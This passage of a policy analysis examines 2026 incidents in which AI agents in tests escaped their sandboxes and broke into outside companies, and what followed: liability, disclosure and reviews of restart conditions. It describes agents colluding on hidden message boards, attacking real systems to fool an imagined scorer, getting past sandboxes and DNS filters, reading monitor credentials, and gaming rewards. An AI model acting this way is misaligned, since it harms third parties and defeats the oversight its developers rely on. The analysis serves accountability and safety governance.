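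In Anthropic's case, a court might have to divide responsibility further, because Irregular supplied the test environment. Above the Law also raises strict liability, under which a developer would pay for harm even if it had been careful. This would make the victim's case much simpler, and the developer chooses to run the test and can insure against the harm. But developers would also pay for accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented.

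### What lawyers may keep from investigators

Mondaq's article on the reporting mandates advises companies to involve lawyers in their incident assessments so that the assessments form part of a privileged internal investigation. Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers, and US courts also protect many documents that a party prepares because it expects litigation.

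Privilege protects legal advice and some analysis, but not the underlying facts. A server log does not become privileged because a company has sent it to a lawyer, and hiring investigators through a law firm does not always protect their report. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit.

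Sharing a privileged report with a victim can end its protection, so lawyers may prefer to share very little. That is bad for a victim who needs the developer's records to find an intruder. The developer should record the facts in a separate document from the start and give it to owners and regulators. The lawyers' assessment of fault can stay in the privileged report.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including the risks considered, the containment measures and who approved it. They regard this record as a defence against claims of recklessness. It could also become the plaintiff's best evidence if it shows that a manager overruled an objection that proved correct. This gives companies a reason to take objections seriously, and investigators will need the record whichever side it helps.

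Fear of admitting fault should matter less in reports to regulators. The Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

### Investigations and pending laws

Hugging Face reported the July attack to the FBI before knowing the source, according to Lowenstein Sandler. *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026) reports that the FBI declined to comment. After OpenAI came forward, The Record could not establish whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, but prosecutors could proceed even if it did.

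A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so even if no incident-reporting law applied, it could examine whether a company described its safeguards accurately. Earlier that month, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, Axios reported. A Senate inquiry can obtain documents and testimony but cannot impose a penalty. California's lawsuit of 16 November is the more immediate legal threat to OpenAI, because a court can order remedies.

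The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests, one about the safety and security of advanced models and the other sent to more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests.

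In October, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. Punto Informatico calls this an investigation, while Hardwareluxx stresses that the Commission has only requested information and has found no infringement. The two descriptions are compatible, since such requests normally come before formal proceedings. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the models itself. The companies might then challenge its authority over pre-release tests, and a court could then settle the dispute about the prototype.

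After the Medicare intrusion, Australia announced that it will make AI breach reporting mandatory. The law may not help the next victim if it only requires developers to inform a regulator, because a developer could then comply without telling the owner of the breached system.

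## Informing the public and admitting outside reviewers

If a developer only warns the owners it has identified privately, other developers may not learn that their own tests could have the same problem. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public post of 21 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*, and found the three break-ins it later disclosed. Without OpenAI's post, victims that had noticed nothing might have kept using exposed credentials for months.

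A developer's admission is more useful to other developers than a victim's announcement, because it shows them that they should check their own tests. Anthropic urged other laboratories in its post to carry out similar reviews. METR (2026), which also runs agents in tests, wrote on 31 August that an initial scan had found no evidence that these agents had hacked third parties, and promised a more detailed update.

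Publication also helps people who defend networks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that Hugging Face's post-mortem contains lines of code and evidence from its systems. Security teams can compare these with their own logs. Once both the victim and the developer have published, readers can also check one account against the other.

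### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI released its account over five weeks.

| Date (2026) | Statement | New information | Effect on the earlier account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | First post | OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test | Identified the unknown attacker |
| 28 July | Update | The agents got out through Artifactory and used four accounts on four other services | The "pre-release model" was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
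| 29 July | Update | CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research were helping to examine the incident | None |
| 5 August | Talk at Black Hat, a security conference | Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and their attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July | The problem was months old and involved agents working together |
| 26 August | Technical report and accompanying post | A dated reconstruction, with the warnings that staff had seen | OpenAI had found the intrusion late |

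OpenAI published its first post one day after linking its agents to the incident at Hugging Face, so some errors were likely. It handled the error in the phrase "pre-release model" well, placing a dated correction above the original wording so readers can see what changed.

OpenAI also needed to correct a sentence about how it discovered the activity. The alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems and came six days after the agents had lost access to Hugging Face. But right after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", and most readers would have concluded that OpenAI had caught that attack. OpenAI did not revise the sentence in either July update, and readers could not tell that it was misleading until OpenAI published the dates.

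Critics wanted those dates and many other details. Forlini (2026), in *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, reported on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called for far more detail about the incident and more visibility into how AI companies use their models internally. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at a competitor, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know how the agents had rationalised what they did. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, posted a 13-point list of questions, including whether the two models had colluded. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no publication date.

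The next day, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he wanted OpenAI to release the details for the industry to study, along with $100 million worth of computing resources for cyber defence. OpenAI's next update consisted of seven bullet points. Fortune compared it with the 23-page post-mortem that Hugging Face published at about the same time.

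Security researcher Marcus Hutchins objected to the tone of OpenAI's first post, saying in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that it was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He had a point, because OpenAI wrote of "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited defenders to apply for access to its models. But he also said that his own press release in such a case would have come from lawyers. If lawyers had spent weeks on the statement, it would have reached Anthropic weeks later.

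By 26 August, OpenAI had answered many of the questions. Its accompanying post describes an agent that recognised an attack on Hugging Face as unauthorised and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation. This account partly answers Schulman, though he had asked for a transcript.

Forlini found that OpenAI's 37-page report still lacked any code, the prompt its researchers had given the agents, and the agents' messages that staff had shown at Black Hat. OpenAI did quote several of the messages in the accompanying post. The missing prompt is a more serious omission, because outsiders cannot check how clearly it ruled out attacks on real systems. Wijk and colleagues say it told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another. Anthropic disclosed that its own prompt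 set no limit on where the model could look, so other developers can quickly check their tests for the same fault.

### Disclosure under pressure

Meta disclosed an incident on 5 August, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed theirs. Google confirmed in September that intrusions had occurred during a May test, but only after The Wall Street Journal had reported them. OpenAI also did not disclose its agents' use of a German-language wiki until Reuters made it public, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

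The UK AI Security Institute went public much faster. It detected unauthorised activity in its tests on 28 July and reported it publicly on 4 August, the date given in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The institute has no model to sell, which may have made the decision to disclose easier.

Press pressure can force a company to disclose an incident only if someone outside the company has noticed something. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure had noticed nothing, so a reporter would have had little evidence to work from. A developer answering a reporter may also confirm only what the reporter already knows, whereas Anthropic searched all the runs it believed could have reached the internet.

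In the Medicare case, OpenAI's delay in privately notifying Services Australia also delayed the public account. OpenAI could not reasonably mention the intrusion in its 26 August blog post because it had not yet told the agency, which should not have had to learn from a blog that it had been breached.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents after the first OpenAI post. The later cases strengthen his argument. The public learned of the intrusions at Google when a newspaper found out, and other developers should not have to rely on the press to learn of such incidents.

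### The METR and Redwood Research review

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine its agents' behaviour, and they agreed terms on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Greenblatt, who had publicly pressed OpenAI for answers a few days earlier. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises over three visits.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues studied almost entirely the week from 7 to 13 July. They saw one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt in early July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question.

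The reviewers received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, so they depended on the company to select the data. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the reviewers reported gaps in this set, OpenAI invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates, from a simpler search for agents that had used the board.

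The reviewers then checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. Other reviewers could use this method to test a company's selection without access to everything the company holds.

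### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The review's most important finding concerns the agents' motive. In ExploitGym, an agent submits a "flag", a piece of hidden data, to prove that it has broken into a program. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would inspect their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating.

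Wijk and colleagues conclude that the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, out of about 1,200 on the board, did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents feared that the scorer would check how they had obtained their flags. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its models broke in to obtain test solutions. Its post of 26 August still called looking up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident, but added that many agents continued the attack because of the imagined scorer. The reviewers' explanation fits the timing better, since agents could calculate the flags about two days before they first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server. Agents probably first went to the internet to look for answers, but that does not explain why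 hundreds of them kept attacking a company when they already had the answers.

The difference affects what other developers should fix. Removing impossible tasks, or letting an agent report without penalty that a task is impossible, would have done more to prevent this attack than hiding the test answers more carefully, which would not have removed the main motive.

### How far to trust the review

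METR and Redwood Research took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their public report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100. The reviewers state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

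Wijk and colleagues also write that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside reviewers in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Reviewers who need the company's goodwill to be admitted again are less free than an investigator with a legal right to enter.

The transcripts were too long for the three reviewers to read themselves, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. The Sol agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The reviewers found no case of Sol lying to them but could not rule it out. In a future review, reviewers could repeat part of the analysis with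 another developer's open-weight model, running it on the company's own machines to keep the transcripts confidential.

I would trust the review on what the agents did and why.

The reviewers disclosed their terms and contradicted OpenAI on the motive, which they probably would not have done if OpenAI had controlled their conclusions. But OpenAI and the reviewers agreed to leave out how much the agents had compromised, whether the safeguards worked, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The review also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, or whether agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Owners therefore cannot use the review to find out whether OpenAI has found every victim.

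### CrowdStrike's role and the review of Anthropic

The security company CrowdStrike did look at the effects on victims. OpenAI says CrowdStrike helped it validate, from the early days of the response, its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's own network, at Hugging Face and to other third parties. OpenAI's technical report lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", meaning it supported OpenAI's lawyers.

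CrowdStrike advised OpenAI's lawyers, which is a normal arrangement after a break-in, and it may well have had better technical access than the other reviewers. But it was working for OpenAI, and legal privilege may protect some of what it wrote. OpenAI's posts do not list the findings that CrowdStrike validated. CrowdStrike's involvement is therefore a reason to think that OpenAI investigated competently, but it does not independently confirm any particular claim.

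Hugging Face provides a better check on the part of the attack it could see, because it had its own logs and published its own account. However, OpenAI contributed to the post-mortem, and Delangue was asking OpenAI for resources at the time.

Anthropic has offered METR broader terms. On 31 August it was still planning a review. By 9 September it had engaged METR for eight weeks, The Straits Times reports, so the first period would run until at least 4 November. METR is to have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. In eight weeks, people should be able to check much more than they could in six days. However, both sides must agree to an extension, so Anthropic can refuse one even if METR wants to continue.

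Preparing for the review led Anthropic to discover its fourth incident. Staff who assemble records for an outside reviewer have to find out which records exist.

### What to publish and what to withhold

A victim may not want the public to know that someone broke into its systems. Apparently for this reason, OpenAI calls one affected service "Organization 1". Anthropic also did not name the organisations its models entered. As a result, nobody outside can ask those organisations whether the developer's account is right. If an affected organisation consents, the developer could let an outside reviewer contact it and then publish whether its account agrees with the developer's.

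Developers should withhold details of a flaw until it is patched. It is harder for outsiders to judge whether protecting trade secrets justifies withholding information. Other developers could have used the training details that OpenAI removed from the reviewers' report to check whether their own training encourages the same behaviour.

Reviewers can also leak what they learn. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May, although it believes they reached no sensitive information. A developer can reduce this risk by having reviewers work on its premises, as OpenAI did.

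Legal risk is the strongest reason for a developer to say little about an incident. California's lawsuit relies partly on OpenAI's alleged admissions about its own incidents, and a competitor that published nothing would have given the state less to cite. Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the more open company at a disadvantage. Requiring every developer to disclose incidents would remove much of that disadvantage.

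A useful public report gives different readers something they can act on or check.

| Content | Who can use it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated timeline, including missed warnings | Developers comparing their own monitoring | OpenAI published one on 26 August |
| Models, disabled safeguards and exact prompt | Developers and researchers looking for the cause | OpenAI described the safeguards but left out the prompt |
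| Technical traces that do not identify victims | Owners searching their logs | Hugging Face published evidence from its systems |
| Number of affected parties, and how many the developer has reached | The public and regulators | Anthropic said in July that it had reached two of three |
| Records searched, and known gaps | Anyone judging a claim of "no evidence" | Wijk and colleagues estimated how much activity their data covered |
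| Terms of any outside review | Readers deciding how far to trust it | The same reviewers disclosed their scope, funding and OpenAI's right to redact |

The developer should publish a short first version as soon as it has warned the owners it can identify, then add updates under dated headings. The first version should state the size of the search, even if the search may be incomplete. Anthropic had published the number of runs its July review covered, so when it found the missed batch, readers could tell that the review had not included every relevant test.

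## Deciding when the model and the evaluations may run again

Recovery usually ends when systems work normally again. After an intrusion by its own model, a developer can repair every server and still have good reason to wait, because the model may try again. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart of 7 July. Before restarting anything, a developer should be able to show that:

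- investigators know how the model got out and which other runs share the fault;
- engineers have closed the routes and let a capable model attack the repairs;
- a monitor that can stop the model is running;
- the affected owners have heard from the developer;
- someone outside the team that wants to resume has approved the restart.

### What the conditions require

Investigators usually face pressure to resume before they know the full cause. By 31 August Anthropic had restarted its cyber evaluations, but it was still studying whether its models had knowingly ignored signs that their targets were real. Restarting was defensible because a test with no internet connection does not rely on the model's good judgement. Anyone who wants to give the same model access to company code should wait for the results of that study.

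Anthropic now asks outside testers to let the model attack the sandbox before an evaluation. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They also check that every task has a solution, and they write the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. If such a claim is false, the model may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the simulation.

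Before July, Anthropic mostly reviewed a sample of evaluation transcripts after the runs had finished. Rep. Casar's office wrote to the company that nothing in its response suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's new classifier works during the run. When a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

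Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists notifying victims among its published terms for restarting. The Medicare case suggests they should. OpenAI had documented that intrusion by 12 August, restarted its largest training run on 28 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. If notification had been a condition, OpenAI would have had to notify the agency at least 13 days earlier or delay the run. If an owner does not respond, documented attempts through several channels should be enough, because otherwise one unresponsive owner could block a restart indefinitely.

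Independent approval is harder to arrange. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its main safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. The leaders are not part of the research team, but they are responsible for the release schedule. A stronger rule would let the advisory group block a restart unless the board committee overruled it.

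### Evaluations, training, internal use and release

A developer should decide separately on each activity, because evidence that makes one safe may say little about another.

| Restart | Particular danger | Additional check |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Agents often run without safeguards, sometimes in their thousands | Every task has a permitted solution, and the prompt sets the boundaries |
| Training run | The model can learn from whatever it gets away with | Engineers have repaired the tasks and chosen a checkpoint from before the behaviour appeared |
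| Internal use | The model works with staff accounts and company code | The new safeguards catch earlier failures, and few people have access at first |
| Public release | Customers use the model in ways the developer did not foresee | Tests cover the version customers will get, including tasks it cannot complete honestly |

Evaluations should normally resume first. If training continues while they are paused, the model may become more capable without anyone measuring what it can do.

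Restarting training also involves choosing which checkpoint to restart from. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its rewards and writing notes to a "reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The company discarded three days of training by going back to an earlier checkpoint, and changed the tasks. If it had only changed the tasks, the model would have kept behaving this way.

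Anthropic later tested the effect of flawed tasks by training a model on 80 real training environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, where another model invented the result of every action, the trained model broke out of its sandbox and attacked imaginary outside companies. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. An ordinary training run contains far fewer flawed tasks, so the experiment does not show how many are tolerable, but it gives a developer good reason to repair them before resuming.

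Anthropic had used a rule of this kind in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments, and each repaired one had to pass a new review before it was used in another run. The reviews were imperfect because staff sometimes dismissed automated warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

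Before a public release, the developer needs to run tests that resemble the incident. In its later assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added a misconfigured hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the rules, to see what a model does.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains how the company restored limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, which had repeatedly looked for ways around its sandbox. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on GitHub, so the model spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and posted them there. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants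 had already seen the method and used it.

During the pause that followed, OpenAI trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. A new monitor follows the whole session, because a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI tested these safeguards by re-creating a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

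Testing safeguards on real failures was a good idea, but the severity ratings look too lenient. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end. It did no damage only because it timed out. The monitor also lets the user decide whether to continue, and the user may be the person who most wants the work finished. That is fine for a minor false alarm, but an attempt to leave the sandbox should go to the security team.

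### The pauses of July and August

After discovering its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored restricted code execution fairly quickly, then examined each workload separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, each workload could resume only with limits on its environment, network and prompt, along with monitoring and review. Lower-risk cyber evaluations did not resume automatically either.

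| Activity | Stopped (2026) | Resumed | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal use of the long-running model | no date given | weeks before 20 July | Monitoring of whole sessions, limited access |
| OpenAI: research runs with code execution or internet tools | about 20 July | one workload at a time | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations | 23 July | by 31 August | Real-time classifier, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
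| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | no date given | mostly by 31 August | Real-time classifier, manual review of some |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | no date given | after two weeks | Hardened environments, wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: largest planned training run | on hold on 18 August | 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | 20 September | 1 October | No internet access, attack tests and repairs |

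OpenAI held back its largest run while it trained and evaluated models on a smaller scale. It lifted the hold on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, which it published in September. Small runs are a sensible trial because staff can check the model's behaviour and the safeguards at lower risk. A larger run may still produce an ability the smaller ones lacked, so the developer has to keep checking after the restart.

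While its evaluations were paused, Anthropic searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations. It found no case of a model breaking through the boundary of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside resources. It did find faulty configurations that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic was still correcting these faults when it announced that internal cyber evaluations were running again. It was therefore relying on the new classifier and stronger isolation to protect against them.

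A model that loses its reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic says it modified the classifier for training to avoid encouraging this evasion. Most training resumed, but some high-risk environments had to wait for a manual review and others for an updated classifier.

### The escape of 20 September

Another OpenAI model escaped 23 days after the large run resumed. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) attributes the escape to a flaw involving DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past the DNS filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, whereas in July it had started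 by shutting down a single evaluation.

The pause lasted 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. (NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to 2 September, but an 11-day pause fits 20 September.)

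OpenAI published the terms three weeks later. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline training environments with several layers of isolation. The company's strongest models had tried to break these environments and succeeded several times. According to the statement quoted by The Tribune, agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across boundaries meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting. Correcting only the September fault would have left those other routes open.

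According to The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online and hide it from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is hard to find, or an easy one that sets off an alarm. The restart therefore depended heavily on the monitors.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but by 22 October they had not verified the patches. An outside check of the patches would have been a sensible condition for the restart.

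### What the safety frameworks require

Large developers publish frameworks for handling more dangerous models in the future. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares early frameworks from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and finds that all set conditions for halting development or deployment if the developer cannot manage the risks. Those conditions depend mainly on a model's capabilities.

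OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified those safeguards. In cybersecurity, one example of Critical capability is finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

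OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which means death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Hugging Face intrusion did far less harm than that. The framework does warn that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk. But it ties safeguards against misalignment to large-scale internal deployment, and testing a prototype may not count as deployment. If existing safeguards seem to be failing, OpenAI commits to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards. The main text does not require a pause after a break-in, notice to the victim or any particular test before a restart.

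OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to explain how it meets new legal requirements, describes how it responds to incidents. Response teams determine the cause, scope and impact, then work on longer-term fixes. OpenAI informs outsiders if the law requires it or if the company considers it advisable. The published procedure does not give conditions for resuming the activity.

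OpenAI had a clearer rule to follow when it measured a dangerous capability. On 7 August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it says was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had also written in its framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

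Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported that the new version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy now relies more on published goals and risk reports. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* includes the goal that its models do not autonomously cause harm, which covers break-ins during tests. But the goal does not specify when staff should stop an evaluation or when they may resume it. In its post of 31 August, Anthropic gives the incidents as the reason for its pauses and does not cite the policy.

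The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses capability levels. It requires a safety review before the external launch of a model that reaches one and, for some levels, before large-scale internal use. The company aims to inform governments if such a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A break-in by a model below these levels would not trigger these steps.

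Capability thresholds let a developer act before anyone gets hurt, but they work badly after a weaker model has already caused harm. Developers could add a rule that if a model enters an outsider's system without permission, comparable runs stop until the restart conditions are met, whatever the model's capability rating.

The White House accord of 29 September may add some outside scrutiny. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check whether a developer had met its own restart conditions, but the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so the company could resume even if the auditor found it had not met them. The accord may also repeat existing promises, since Anthropic (2026) noted in July that the voluntary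 frameworks it follows overlap considerably.

### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, during its second long pause, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, including training, so a developer would have to justify a training run even if it never planned to release the model.

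A safety case for a restart might begin with the claim that the run will not lead to unauthorised access to anyone else's systems. The developer would support this by arguing that the model has no route out, that a monitor would detect an escape and that staff could stop it in time. Each argument needs its own evidence, such as the results of attack tests, monitoring trials and timed shutdown drills. Reviewers can then see which arguments depend on untested assumptions.

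One such assumption is that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that agents escape the sandbox in one run out of 1,000, and the monitor misses one escape in 10. If the failures are independent, 50,000 runs would produce about 50 escapes, and the monitor would miss about five. If an agent that escapes can usually disable the monitor too, nearly all 50 could go unnoticed. These numbers are invented, but on 19 July OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security sensors.

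A safety case is harder to write for a training run because the model changes during the run, and evidence about the first checkpoint may not hold for the last one. The case should therefore list the capabilities and behaviours that would invalidate it. Staff should test for these at intervals and pause the run if any appear.

The developer writes the safety case for its own project, and even a well-organised one can leave out the most likely failure. An outside reviewer should be able to demand missing evidence and try to break the safeguards. Reports of OpenAI's restart on 1 October, three days after its proposal, describe attack tests and repairs but mention no safety case.

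### What a pause costs

OpenAI says meeting its new security standards came at great cost and delayed its research. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* calls the continuing expense of monitoring a "hidden operational tax". Critics can also argue that pauses delay defensive research, because the models that break into systems are also good at finding flaws for others to repair.

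The September pause suggests that a developer can protect much of this work. While testing its new defences, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They released one after OpenAI reported the flaw, according to The Straits Times. A developer can therefore exempt defensive work in an isolated environment from a pause. OpenAI took a similar approach in August, when it moved safety and alignment research to its new environments first.

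A more serious objection is that a developer that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to a less careful rival without making the world safer. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It may do so only if it says so publicly, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and still protects the public better than the rival does.

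This reasoning has some force for a public release, because withholding a model achieves less once people can get a similar one elsewhere. It does not justify running a test that agents can escape. If OpenAI's agents break into a company, they do new harm, however many dangerous models OpenAI's rivals have released. The pauses with known lengths were also short, and eleven days is unlikely to decide a race between large companies.

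Longer pauses would cost more, and a company may reasonably hesitate to bear the cost alone. Anthropic has called for the industry to adopt a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development. Such an arrangement could require every developer to stop comparable runs after a break-in and meet the same conditions before resuming. Someone would have to verify that the runs had stopped, and OpenAI's discovery of a forgotten checkpoint in July suggests that even the developer may not know whether they have.
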